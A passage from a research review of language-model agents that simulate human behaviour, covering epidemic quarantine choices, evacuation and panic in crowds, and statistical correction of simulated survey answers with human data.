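3. GPT-3.5 answers whether the resident should stay home all day and gives a reason.
4. Residents who go out meet a fixed number of others who are also out, and infected ones may pass on the virus.
5. The program counts the residents who have reached the fourth day of their infection. That count becomes the next day's news.

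For an invented resident, the prompt might read roughly:

> You are Dana Cole, 43, outgoing and anxious. You have a light cough. You know about the Catasat virus. The newspaper reports that 0.7% of the town caught it yesterday. You work to support yourself. Should you stay home all day?

Epidemiologists summarize the speed of an outbreak with R₀, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. In the first version of the town,

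R₀ = 5 contacts a day × 0.1 chance of infection per contact × 6 days = 3

If a share m of infected residents go out, and a share S of the town can still catch the virus, each case leads to roughly R = R₀ × m × S new ones. Cases grow while R is above 1, so with an R₀ of 3 and nobody immune, the outbreak shrinks once fewer than a third of infected residents go out.

Williams and colleagues ran three versions of the town ten times each, with 100 residents in every run. When residents had no information about health, almost all of them caught the virus in a single wave. When they knew their own symptoms, the sick tended to stay home and the peak was lower. When they also read the news, healthy residents stayed home as cases rose. Fewer people caught the virus, and the epidemic lasted about twice as long. Some runs had one wave and others had several, which also happened in towns of 1,000 residents.

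Dewberry Hollow has several waves of infection, as COVID-19 did, but these are weak evidence that its residents behave like people. The town's news counts people on their fourth day of infection, so residents respond to case counts that are days old. They keep going out while infections climb, stay home after the peak, and go out again once the count has fallen. A one-line formula that cuts outings in proportion to old case counts can produce waves for the same reason. The curve shows that the residents respond late, but not that they respond as much as real people would.

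Some of the individual simulated decisions look doubtful. A light cough multiplied the odds of staying home by about 300, slightly more than a fever and a cough together did. Real office workers probably respond very differently to a light cough than to a fever and a cough.

The invented name also does little to hide the resemblance to COVID-19, which GPT-3.5's training text covers. Later models were trained on even more text about the pandemic, so none of them offers as clean a test as GPT-3 did for partisan attitudes.

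### When every agent quarantines

*Mimic or Miss*, by Wannack, Mohanty and Salathé, describes a student project at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, in which a simulated response to an epidemic failed badly. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a personality type and the current infection rate, and it chose whether the agent would socialize more, less or as usual. With no infections, contrarian agents socialized more and indifferent ones changed nothing. Once infections passed 1%, agents of every personality quarantined, no matter how high the rate was. The researchers suggest safety training or biased training text as possible causes but did not test either.

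Such an on-off response could produce waves too. Everyone would hide when infections passed 1%, cases would fall, and everyone would come out again.

The refined version gave agents a memory like the one in Smallville and a fuller daily life. They read the news, planned their day, talked to each other and thought about their symptoms. They isolated more gradually as cases rose, and personality again affected their behavior. Wannack and colleagues call this a good approximation, although similar biases remained. They judged it by whether it followed the logic of real pandemics, including multiple peaks, not by comparing it with data on human decisions. They changed so much at once that it is unclear which change helped.

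### What one word can do

To measure how much the wording matters, Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, returned to Dewberry Hollow and changed small parts of the prompt. They ran each version five times with 100 residents and fitted

share going out = a + b × cases + c × cases² + d × (1 for the new prompt, 0 for the old)

so that d is the average shift at the same level of reported cases.

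| Change | Shift in the share going out |
|---|---|
| "Knows about" the virus becomes "is aware of" | −1.5 points (not significant) |
| "Knows" becomes "learns" | −10 points |
| The resident already has enough savings | +9 points |
| All residents have women's names | 0 points (not significant) |
| All residents are named Jose or Maria | −2 points (not significant) |

The researchers had expected savings to keep people at home. They suggest the model may treat someone who works without needing the money as someone who enjoys working. The effect grew with the outbreak, reaching about 11 points when 3% of the town was newly ill.

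A shift of ten percentage points in the share of infected residents who go out can decide whether an outbreak grows. If R₀ is 3 and nobody is immune, R is 1.2 and cases rise when 40% go out, but R is 0.9 and cases fall when 30% do. A planner can't tell from the simulation whether "knows" or "learns" in the prompt gives more realistic results. Under every prompt, residents went out less as cases rose, so the direction of the response is more robust than its level. The study's cost figures date from June 2023, and newer models may be less sensitive to single words.

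*An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making* (Khaokaew, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from larger changes of context. Four small open models decided whether residents of Atlanta and San Francisco with flu symptoms would get tested and report them. Adding or removing details about personal risk, quarantine and family changed the cities' reporting rates by 25% to 35%. Richer and better-educated groups reported more often under every prompt.

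Khaokaew and colleagues compared simulated reporting only indirectly with human behavior, using real Americans' intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Both rose with income and education, but they are different behaviors, so their levels cannot be compared. The scenario was an invented flu in 2030 that killed about 1% of patients, nearly all of them over 75, and often caused no symptoms. That description closely resembles COVID-19.

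### Contacts during the French lockdowns

Tests against real epidemics can show whether the level is right. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2026) started with contact diaries that French people had kept before the pandemic. For each week from March 2020 to July 2021, they used three language models to simulate which contacts each person would keep, given the rules and the state of the epidemic. They compared the results with contact estimates from mobility data.

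During the first lockdown, simulated average daily contacts fell from 12.67 to between 3.15 and 3.74, depending on the model, close to the 3.44 implied by mobility data. Changes over time also matched fairly well, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.85. The models were less accurate about age groups. In the second lockdown, adolescents' simulated contacts fell by 62% to 80%, compared with 53% in the mobility estimates.

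The same study shows that a model can fit total hospital admissions well and still get the ages of patients wrong, so a good fit proves little. Mao and colleagues rescaled the contacts in every version of their model to fit total admissions. A version that kept the pre-pandemic pattern of who meets whom came within about 2% of the total, but it overestimated admissions of adults under 65 by 24% and underestimated those of older people by 10%. With contacts from GPT-4o mini, the errors were 10% and 3%. Contacts based on mobility data also did well on this test.

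The researchers then made four-week forecasts from 13 starting dates in autumn 2020. The simulation beat a baseline that used the same epidemic model but held contacts constant at the latest level estimated from mobility data. Its average error was 1,298, against 2,443 for the baseline, on a measure for forecasts that give ranges. Most of the gain came after the first week of the forecasts. In the first week, a standard statistical forecast did as well as the simulation.

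The forecasts were worst when the government changed the rules. If restrictions tightened after the starting date, the simulation's forecasts of contacts were, by the fourth week, on average 50% higher than the estimates it made once it had the new rules. A planner would need to forecast the government's decisions as well as the public's response to them.

Leakage could explain part of the success. All three models came out in 2024 or 2025, after people had been writing about the French lockdowns for years. The prompts did not name the disease and the forecasts used no later data, but a description of the rules might be enough for a model to reproduce what happened under them.

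### Players of an epidemic game

Studying a fictional outbreak in a game avoids some of this problem. The Pandemic Sciences Institute at the University of Oxford helped develop "epigames", in which a fictional pathogen spreads through a smartphone app as players go about their day at a workplace or conference. The app uses Bluetooth to record who comes near whom. *App-based Epidemic Game to Model Belief-Behavior Mapping and Cost Incentives* (Colubri, Grozdani and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of voluntary quarantine that used an epigame at the American University of Iraq-Baghdad.

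In *The Epi-LLM Framework*, Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues (2026) had four language models play by similar rules for 15 simulated days. An agent in quarantine earned 5 points and was safe that day. An active agent earned 10 or 15 points, depending on its group, but risked infection and could die, which would erase its score. Each agent also received beliefs taken from a real player's survey answers, such as a belief about how serious an infection would be.

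The main belief concerned the seriousness of infection, and agents who thought it more serious quarantined more, as the players had. Beliefs and group explained about as little of the agents' behavior as of the players', with a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of explained variation) of 0.055 for agents and 0.072 for players. But two populations can have equally weak links between belief and behavior and still quarantine at very different rates. The prompt also listed the beliefs and included an instruction to use them, so some link was to be expected.

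The agents only partly reproduced the differences between human groups. A higher cost of quarantine discouraged some agents, but they did not show the human pattern in which strong health beliefs changed how much the cost mattered. Telling agents that they lived in China, Iraq, Kenya or the United Kingdom made no significant difference. This does not show that the models ignore culture, because the prompt presented the country only as an influence on exposure and did not mention trust or local norms.

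In the runs with country labels, the quarantine rate rose from about 5% in the first three days to between 58% and 65% on day six, then declined. Ferencz and colleagues do not give the players' daily rates, so readers can't tell from the comparison whether the level or timing was realistic.

The players' results are unlikely to have been in the models' training data, because the trial came out in January 2026, after at least three of the four models did. That data does, however, cover real quarantines during COVID-19.

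### Beijing in 2020 and 2021

A further test used what people said they did in a real epidemic. Researchers had surveyed 980 Beijing residents in December 2020 and 120 others in August 2021 about 11 precautions, including wearing masks in elevators, washing hands and avoiding frozen food. In *From Risk Perception to Behavior*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) matched 120 people from the first round to the 120 in the second by age, gender, education and occupation. GPT-4o received each person's background, the state of the epidemic, local restrictions and the person's rating of the risk, then estimated how likely the person was to take each precaution.

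| Setting | Examples of real behavior in the prompt | Precautions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | 8 of 11 |
| Few-shot | A third of the December 2020 respondents | 9 of 11 |
| Cross-context | December 2020, to predict August 2021 | 7 of 11 |

A precaution passed if a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did not find a clear difference between the simulated and real answers. The test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,

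D = max |F(simulated) − F(real)|

and Chen and colleagues counted a failure only when the probability of such a gap arising by chance was below 0.001. With 120 people on each side, the usual approximation puts that limit at a gap of about 25 percentage points. If 60% of residents always washed their hands and the simulation predicted 36%, it would pass. Smaller groups allow even larger gaps.

The level is therefore only roughly right for the precautions that passed. The test compares whole distributions, so it does not show whether the simulation identified which residents took precautions. Predictions of mask wearing failed in the cross-context setting, both in elevators and in green spaces. Chen and colleagues think mask wearing depends heavily on local rules and conditions, and failing to predict such behavior is a serious weakness in a tool meant for new conditions.

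The researchers also had GPT-4o update each person's sense of risk between the two dates and predict behavior from the updated risk. Most precautions passed this test, but it included only those that had passed an earlier one. The main results also leave out a simple baseline forecast that people in August 2021 would behave as similar people had in December 2020.

GPT-4o's training text covers both dates. The survey results came out in 2025, after this version of the model, so that text probably included general information about the period but not the results.

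### Fatigue or a new situation

People may follow precautions less as an epidemic drags on, even if the danger stays the same. Chen and colleagues simulated December 2022, when China dropped most of its COVID-19 controls. The average sense of risk, on a six-point scale, had fallen from 4.16 to 3.73 between two real surveys, and was 3.62 in the simulation. Avoidance of frozen food, on a five-point scale, had fallen from 3.61 to 3.20 between the surveys, and was 2.99 in the simulation.

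Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to pandemic fatigue, but they had no human data from after the change. The prompt also described a less deadly virus and the end of restrictions, either of which could reduce concern without fatigue. Separating fatigue from changed circumstances would require surveying the same people repeatedly, but the two Beijing rounds had different respondents.

The residents of Dewberry Hollow cannot develop epidemic fatigue, because their prompts contain no memory of earlier days. A resident with the same symptoms and the same news gets the same prompt on day 60 as on day 5. The regression by Williams and colleagues shows that each additional case had less effect when cases were already high, although they describe this as responses to the news diminishing over time. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the decline in quarantine after day six of the epidemic game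 either. By the end, at least 95% of the agents had caught the virus, so most had little reason to quarantine.

### American vaccination choices in 2020

Willingness to be vaccinated is a harder test of change over time, because it changed a lot within a year. *Evaluating the Bias in LLMs for Surveying Opinion and Decision Making* (Khaokaew, Salim and colleagues, 2025) gave four small open models a person's demographics and level of worry, and a description of one of four periods in 2020. It compared their answers with the Understanding America Study, a large national survey panel.

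| Period | Real people who would refuse | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | about 25% | Llama 3 |
| April–June | slightly more | Llama 3 |
| July–September | over 40% | Gemma 2 |
| October–December | under 40% | Ministral |

No model was accurate throughout. Llama 3 matched the early level of refusal but missed much of the later rise. With four models, one will often be close in any given period, but a planner in July 2020 could not have known which one to trust.

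The paper defines "vaccine acceptance" as the share who would not get vaccinated, so a higher figure means more refusal. By that definition, Black respondents were the most likely to refuse. Gemma 2 roughly reproduced the order of racial groups, with refusal above 70% for Black personas, while the other models showed little difference between groups. Gemma 2's refusal rates also varied widely by education, with the lowest group's rate only 6% of the highest group's.

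All four models were released after the vaccines, and the researchers acknowledge that the training text may have included related survey findings. Even with that possible advantage, the models did not reproduce how opinion changed.

### Facts that do not reach the agents

A model can have the right information and still simulate people whose behavior contradicts it. In *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models*, Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind (2026) tested this by simulating people who inject drugs, a group at high risk of hepatitis C. They ran each of 224 profiles twice, once with stable housing and once homeless. They then checked 28 relationships whose direction is known from earlier research, such as more syringe sharing among homeless people.

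| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when asked about the relationship | 93% | 89% | 82% |
| Correct in simulated behavior | 64% | 46% | 68% |
| Housing effects whose direction changed after rewording | 17% | 7% | 43% |

All three models' answers correctly linked homelessness to more syringe sharing, but in GPT-OSS-120B's simulation, people shared slightly less when homeless. The Claude and DeepSeek simulations had nobody enrolled in drug treatment, so any relationship that depended on variation in treatment counted as a failure. When those relationships are excluded, 68% to 82% of the rest had the correct direction.

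The study did not cover COVID-19 or changes over time, and it mainly scored the direction of effects. But it used recent models, and its result complicates the usual concern about leakage. Training on facts about an epidemic may inflate a model's score, but it does not ensure that the people it simulates will act on those facts. Asking a model whether workers without sick pay are more likely to go to work ill is therefore a poor check on a simulation. A better check is to simulate the same worker with and without sick pay, reword the prompt, and see whether the direction of the difference stays the same.

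## Crowds, panic and mutual help

Unlike agents in most epidemic simulations, which respond to a daily case count, agents in a crowd simulation respond within seconds to the faces, shouts and movements around them. One frightened agent can therefore alarm the next. Some designers expect people to panic, although disaster researchers find panic flight rare. Language models, however, tend toward polite agreement, which could hide fear and conflict. Neither bias consistently determines the result, which depends heavily on the model, the personalities in the prompt and the actions the designer allows.

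### From an alarm to a step

Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, simulates crowds of 10 to 26 agents. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, decides how each agent feels and acts. The program repeats this cycle for each agent about every three seconds:

1. It works out what the agent perceives. An agent sees others up to 8 meters away unless a wall or another body blocks the view, hears screams from up to 20 meters, and feels pressure when the crowd slows it down.
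2. It describes all this in sentences and adds the agent's personality, goal and six latest memories, which cover roughly the last 15 to 20 seconds.
3. The model returns a target emotion as two numbers from −1 to 1. Valence is how pleasant the agent feels and arousal is how worked up it is. The program moves each number halfway from its old value to the target.
4. In the same reply, the model picks a facial expression, gesture, sound and style of movement from fixed lists. It also picks an intention: continue toward the goal, follow someone calm, stop, or help.
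5. Ordinary crowd software finds a path, avoids collisions and moves the agent. Its neighbors perceive the new behavior, and the cycle starts again.

For an invented agent, the prompt might read roughly:

> You worry easily. An alarm is ringing in the building, and it could be a fire or a drill. You feel slightly uneasy (valence −0.1, arousal 0.3). A woman three meters ahead looks frightened and is shielding her head. How do you feel now, and what do you do?

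If the model returns targets of −0.6 and 0.8, the agent's valence becomes −0.35 and its arousal 0.55. Durupinar places any agent with negative valence and arousal above 0.35 in the "panic quadrant", so this agent now counts as panicked even if it only walks a little faster.

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling*, use a similar cycle to simulate a plaza where an armed attacker pursues 11 pedestrians. Each agent receives a text map on which A marks the attacker, D a person lying motionless, and a question mark anything out of sight. A separate call to the model rewrites the agent's memory in at most 1,200 characters, and anything the new version omits is lost.

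### Where the designer's beliefs enter

*Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* calls human behavior in disasters "irrational, heterogeneous, and difficult to predict", and gives delaying, collecting belongings and assisting relatives as examples. Disaster researchers document the same behavior but usually find a reason for it, such as a child who is still at school. The paper's framework instead gives each persona a likelihood of delaying and a propensity to help others, so a simulated person may delay because of a trait the designer assigned, while a real person's delay would depend on who is missing.

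Ma and colleagues built their beliefs about fear into a formula. When a calm agent sees something frightening, the program sets

fear = min(1, κz), with κ = 1 + (N − 50)/100

where z is the strength of the most frightening sight and N is the agent's score for neuroticism, the tendency to worry, with an average of 50. Their "anxious-conformist" agents have an N of 72 and their "calm-independent" ones an N of 30. If z is 0.5, the anxious agent's fear is 0.61 and the calm one's is 0.40. The program describes these levels as "afraid" and "alert" in the prompts, so the two agents differ before the language model has made any decision.

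The prompt also requires agents to report "danger" after seeing the attacker or a body, and they did so 99.6% of the time. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, this figure measures compliance with the prompt, so it is not evidence of how people recognize a threat.

Durupinar wrote no rule for passing emotion between agents, but did choose their personalities, and that choice largely determined the result. In one test, 24 agents heard an alarm that could have been real, false or a drill. No agent started out panicked, and Durupinar varied only the crowd's average neuroticism. The table gives shares of all the moments when the model assessed an agent.

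| Average neuroticism (0 to 1) | In the "panic quadrant" | Visible signs of alarm | Fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 4% | 3.5% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 70% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 98% | 91% |

Durupinar's ordinary crowds have an average anxiety of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.16 between individuals. In a crowd averaging 0.9, the average person would be 2.5 standard deviations more anxious than usual, and a real building is unlikely to contain such a crowd. The middle row is more worrying for a planner, because a crowd only slightly more anxious than average spent most of its time fleeing from what might have been a drill. People in real emergencies more often stop to find out what is happening.

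In the calmest crowd, the rate of panic depends heavily on how panic is defined. Agents were panicked 30% of the time by the emotional measure, but they showed visible alarm only 4% of the time. Raising the arousal threshold from 0.35 to 0.55 lowers the 30% to 13%.

### How alarm spreads between agents

When a whole crowd of agents becomes alarmed, they may have frightened one another or all responded to the same bell. To separate these explanations, Durupinar placed 26 agents in a long lane, with no bell and no description of the situation, and made four agents at one end panic. Alarm spread down the lane at about one meter per second, reaching 97% of the agents within 12 meters of the four but only 15% of those farthest away. When agents could not perceive each other's expressions, the share of time the other 22 agents spent in the panic quadrant fell from 60% to 9%, so most of the alarm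 passed between agents.

The evidence from the simulated building is weaker. Agents whose neighbors looked alarmed tended to feel worse at the next step, but this link disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between runs and for the general rise in alarm over time. The bell may have caused much of the alarm.

Sounds spread the most alarm because they reached the most agents. Among visible signals, gestures had more effect than facial expressions. According to the model's stated reasons, agents took a neighbor shielding their head as a sign of outside danger, but a fearful face only as a sign of how that person felt. This explanation is plausible for people too, but nobody has checked it against a human crowd. Durupinar warns against designing an evacuation from these results alone.

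### Expressed fear and panicked action

*Psychology-driven LLM Agents for Explainable Panic Prediction on Social Media* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) predicts panic in what people write, which may not match what they do. A person can write "I'm terrified" and then calmly pack a bag. The study used posts by 9,065 Twitter users from around the time of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. It counted 3,240 of them (36%) as panicked because they expressed panic in at least one post after the storm.

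The users wrote an average of 126 posts each after the storm, so someone with 125 calm posts and one frightened one counts as panicked. The rule also magnifies labeling errors. Suppose every user wrote 126 calm posts and the labeling wrongly flagged 0.35% of them. The share of users with at least one flagged post would be

1 − (1 − 0.0035)¹²⁶ ≈ 0.36

or the same 36%, without anyone having panicked. The real labels are surely better than that, since human annotators checked many of them, but the example shows how little the total reveals about how frightened people were. It reveals even less about whether anybody fled, pushed or abandoned a relative.

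To predict who would post in panic, Liu and colleagues built a profile of each user from earlier posts. A language model playing the user then filled in a questionnaire about readiness for disasters, estimated its own chance of panicking and wrote posts about the storm. The model then ran four checks to reject posts that did not fit the user or the facts, and a separate classifier tested the rest for panic.

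The system's predictions were correct for 86% of users, compared with 73% for a random forest and 66% for a forecast that nobody panics. It found 90% of the panicked users but also flagged many who had not panicked. Its scores imply that it labeled about 41% of users as panicked, when the true share in the test was 34%. Without the four checks, its accuracy fell to 71%, slightly below the random forest's.

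Durupinar's simulation comes closer to action, because its agents can flee. But fleeing in the simulation is a style of movement, and running from a suspected fire can be sensible. Pushing through other people would be closest to what Quarantelli means by panic flight. Agents have a setting for how hard they push, but the published results do not report how they used it.

### Agreeable agents in danger

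Tuned models have the opposite bias. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models hold group chats and compared the chats with two collections of human conversations. The simulated messages were more positive and more alike, and contained fewer words of disagreement. Topics raised early dominated for longer. When the researchers let one model invent the participants, up to 62% were professionals such as engineers and teachers, a group that makes up about 10% of the world's workers. A planner who lets a model invent a crowd may therefore get one with hardly any laborers or farm workers.

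Bian and colleagues suspect that tuning contributes to the cheerful tone, because people who rate answers for training tend to prefer positive ones. Two reasoning models were less affected. A third model's chats became more positive as groups grew from about five participants to 32, but the human conversations were all between two people, so the larger groups have no human benchmark.

The researchers warn that such a simulation of a health crisis could show everyone calmly discussing the problem and miss panic buying. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that their chats involved no danger, shortage or shared task.

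Studies that do include danger have conflicting results. When Liu and colleagues directly asked DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o which Twitter users would panic, the models identified 1% or fewer of those who did. Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses negative emotion. Yet when they used DeepSeek-V3 in the full system, the procedure around the model raised the prediction from almost nobody to two users in five, which was too many.

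Changing the model can have as large an effect. Durupinar repeated the lane experiment with GPT-4o-mini, and no agent outside the original four entered the panic quadrant in any of 20 runs. Those four were supposed to be panicking but showed visible alarm only 3% of the time, compared with 98% under Gemini. Because the others had almost nothing to react to, the experiment does not show whether they would have resisted panic. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini did return strongly negative emotions when Durupinar described a scene of alarmed people to it.

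Once alarm has started, reassurance may do little to stop it. In another of Durupinar's tests, one panicked agent joined an ordinary crowd in a building with a ringing alarm, and the others showed alarm 46% of the time. Replacing four of the 24 agents with calm, helpful ones, who called out reassurance almost constantly, reduced this to 31%.

The two biases can occur together. In the war game by Lamparth and colleagues, simulated players were too harmonious in discussion but could still choose more aggressive moves than the experts did. A crowd of agreeable agents might likewise all accept the first alarming interpretation and run. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a researcher could plant a false rumor in simulated and human groups and count how many members question it.

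### What the studies compared with real crowds

Of these groups, only Yang and colleagues compare a simulated evacuation with a real disaster. They simulated Arahama, a Japanese village that a tsunami hit about an hour after the 2011 earthquake. Their agents have personalities and a record of past decisions, exchange information, and travel on foot or by car. In a conference poster, they compare the results with those of a conventional rule-based model and with two reported figures: 200 to 300 casualties, and 520 people who took refuge in tall buildings. They also compare the routes people used, and conclude that the language-model version is closer to observed behavior.

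The poster gives no numerical error for any of these comparisons. Even a perfectly matched total would not show that the agents behaved for the right reasons. Leakage is also possible, since people had written about the 2011 tsunami for more than a decade before the simulation.

The plaza study by Ma and colleagues has a more striking result, but it includes no human data. Across 64 runs with 704 agents in total, 460 of the 514 agents who learned of a usable exit escaped (89.5%), compared with 2 of the 190 who did not learn of one (1.05%).

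Most of that gap follows from the program's rules. The program rejects any route over ground an agent has not observed, so agents can rarely leave without finding an exit. Agents whom the attacker killed early also had less time to find one. Less obviously, of the agents who saw a usable exit themselves, 91% escaped, compared with 52% of those who heard about one from someone else. Ma and colleagues say that the correspondence between their agents' judgments and people's "remains to be established".

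The hierarchical agents had an even smaller validation test, in which one cautious and one risk-prone agent walked home past a fire. The cautious one kept farther away, which confirms that the model followed its instructions. The researchers plan to compare their agents' routes with those of people in a virtual-reality experiment.

The most detailed comparison with a human crowd comes from an event without danger. Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, filmed about 12,300 people leaving a university graduation in 2025 and again in 2026, and compared three simulations with the film. In the first, a conventional model, everyone waits for a random time and then walks to the nearest exit. The measured area was half empty after 7.8 minutes in this simulation, but the real crowd took more than 11.

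In the second version, GPT-6 Luna chose where each agent went and let families agree on an exit. The agents now walked in more realistic directions, but they left even faster because they spread out over more exits and met less congestion. The film showed families meeting on the track and taking photographs by the stage. The agents could wait, but their list of actions did not include going somewhere together and staying there.

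Zhao and colleagues added that option in the third version. The typical error in the number of people present fell by 276 from the second version. People's positions also became more accurate, but their directions became somewhat less accurate. They tested only 16 settings of each language-model version, once each, but the count improved in all 16.

The language model did not compensate for the missing action. The designers noticed the problem because they had film of the real crowd, which they would not have for a new kind of emergency. An agent that cannot go back for a child will head for the exit, so the simulated evacuation will look faster than a real one.

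### Delay, family gathering and help

None of these studies compares simulated delay, family gathering or help for strangers with what people did in an emergency. The systems include some of these behaviors, but mostly as fixed rules or as options whose use the studies don't report.

| Study | Delay | Family gathering | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Agents start out moving; the paper defines a measure of delay but gives no result | Not included | Escaping agents shout automatically and some pass on exits; no action for aiding the injured |
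| Durupinar | Agents can stop; no departure times | Not included | An option, with no count of how often agents chose it |
| *Hierarchical Generative Agents* | A trait of the persona | An option, with no result | An option, with no result |
| Zhao and colleagues | Random wait before leaving the seat | Tested at a graduation | Not included |

Delay is the easiest of the three to test, because human data exist. Durupinar's whole evacuation takes about one minute, less time than a typical World Trade Center survivor took to start leaving. Ma and colleagues' agents chose to move in 99.8% of their decisions. A researcher could place agents on the same floors as those survivors, with the same smoke and announcements, and compare the departure times, although the attacks are so well documented that leakage would be a serious concern.

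Help is harder to test because a model could produce it for the wrong reason. In the plaza simulation, a person on the ground is only a sign of danger, so agents cannot help the injured the way passengers did when they tied tourniquets after the London bombings. If a "help" action were added, agents might assist everyone in any situation because developers tune models to be helpful, and the result would look like mutual aid. Helpfulness also depends on personality in Durupinar's calm agents and the hierarchical personas, whereas Drury attributes it to a bond that forms when strangers face the same danger.

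Researchers could test these explanations against each other by describing the same injured stranger to the same persona twice, once as a fellow passenger in a bombed train and once as someone whose emergency does not affect the persona. If Drury is right, people should help more in the first case, and a simulation that produces equal help in both would have failed to reproduce the mechanism, even if it predicted the correct total amount of help on the train.

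## Correcting simulations with human data before using them in planning

Simulated people exaggerate some reactions, miss others and agree with one another too much. Planners could still use the simulations if they measured these errors against a sample of real people and subtracted them. The statistical method for this is simple, but it needs answers from the population facing the crisis, and nobody has those when a new kind of crisis begins.

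### Two ways to justify a simulated result

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska, Sun and Shaw compare two strategies for using simulated answers. In heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated and human answers match in one setting, then rely on simulated answers alone in a related one. For example, a team might check simulated decisions against human decisions from three hurricanes, then simulate a fourth without interviewing anybody. In statistical calibration, researchers question a small human sample in the new setting, measure the simulation's error there and use that measurement to correct a larger simulated sample.

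Heuristic validation gives a trustworthy estimate only if the model did not train on the situations it will simulate and its errors are unrelated to whatever the researcher is studying. If the model made opposite errors for homeowners and renters, for example, any comparison between them would be distorted even if the total were right. To rule out such errors, researchers would need the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace. High accuracy does not guarantee a trustworthy estimate either. In a demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, 90% of a model's labels were correct, but an analysis based on them was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

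The test for a match can also be too easy to pass. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalyzed GPT-4's predictions for the archive of 70 survey experiments. In a standard equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, 58 of 156 predicted effects matched the human ones. A forecast that no message has any effect also passed in 42 of those 58 cases.

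Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic methods for exploration, where a later human study tests whatever the simulation suggests. They reject these methods for confirmation, which means establishing that a claim about people is true. Calibration can support confirmation, but only if the human and simulated samples represent the same population, the model has not trained on the human answers, and there are enough of those answers to estimate the error.

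### Adding the average error back

The basic correction comes from a method called prediction-powered inference. Let f(x) be the simulated answer for a person with profile x, and y a real person's answer. A planner simulates N people, surveys n real ones, and also simulates each of those n from their profiles. Then

corrected estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [yᵢ − f(xᵢ)]

The first sum runs over the large simulated sample and the second over the people in the survey. The model does not have to be accurate for the correction to work. If it overstates evacuation by 20 points on average, the average difference is about −20 points, which cancels the error.

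Suppose 70% of 10,000 simulated residents evacuate. For 200 surveyed residents, the simulation predicts 68%, but only 45% say they will leave. The corrected estimate is

70% + (45% − 68%) = 47%

The survey alone gives an estimate of 45%. The simulation adds two points because it predicts slightly less evacuation among the surveyed residents than in the whole town, which suggests that the survey slightly overrepresented people inclined to stay. The 200 residents reported only what they intend to do, so 47% is an estimate of how many people in the town intend to evacuate.

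The correction applies to the town as a whole. The 23-point error could be 5 points for car owners and much more for people without cars, so a planner ordering buses would need to estimate the error separately for each group. If only 30 of the 200 people have no car, chance alone would typically move their result by about 9 points.

### How many interviews a simulation is worth

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the variance of the corrected estimate as approximately

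Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

compared with Var(y)/n for the survey alone. With 10,000 simulated people, Var(f)/N is already negligible, so simulating a million would hardly help. What matters is whether the differences y − f vary less than the answers themselves, which depends on how well the model predicts who will leave.

In the example, the survey alone has a typical chance error of 3.5 points. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* found a correlation of about 0.2 between digital twins' answers and real answers. At that correlation, the corrected estimate for a yes-or-no question has a typical error of 4.3 points, so the planner would do better to use the survey alone. The simulation helps only when the correlation exceeds about 0.48.

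A refinement prevents this loss by giving the simulation a weight λ:

estimate = survey average − λ × (simulated average for the surveyed people − simulated average for everyone)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic correction, and setting λ = 0 gives the survey alone. At the best weight, the result is about as precise as a survey of n/(1 − r²) people, where n is the actual survey size and r is the correlation. For a survey of 200 people and r = 0.2, that is 200/0.96, or about 208 people. The 10,000 simulated residents therefore add as much precision as about eight more interviews, or about 67 if r = 0.5.

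Gains in real surveys have been similarly small. Wei and Zhu tested 83 questions from two large US surveys and found that using the best language model improved estimates as much as adding 2.6% more respondents for health questions and 2.8% more for opinion questions. For conventional prediction models trained on earlier surveys, the equivalent figures were 12.2% and 7.5%. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) found that the best weight to give the language model's predictions was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one dataset and 40 of 133 in another. Hullman and colleagues cite somewhat larger gains of 13% to 14%, but they also ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to estimate the model's error would be just as satisfied using those answers alone.

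One advantage of language models in a new crisis is that they don't need earlier answers to the same question. When Wei and Zhu predicted how people rate their own health, GPT-5-mini did about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 respondents.

Planners can also use simulations to decide how many real people to ask each question. Ye and Yoganarasimhan used past surveys to predict which new questions a language model would answer badly, then assigned more human respondents to those. Correction alone cut the squared error by 3.6% and 1.5% in their two datasets, and adding the reassignment increased the reductions to 11.4% and 10.5%. An emergency office might likewise ask fewer people whether they own a car and more people whether they trust the warning.

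Researchers can also train the model on human answers, but they need separate answers to measure its error, which would otherwise look too small. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, divided 1,000 human answers between training and correction and got the best results by keeping 60% to 80% for correction. Correction brought the bias below 5%.

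### When there is nobody to survey yet

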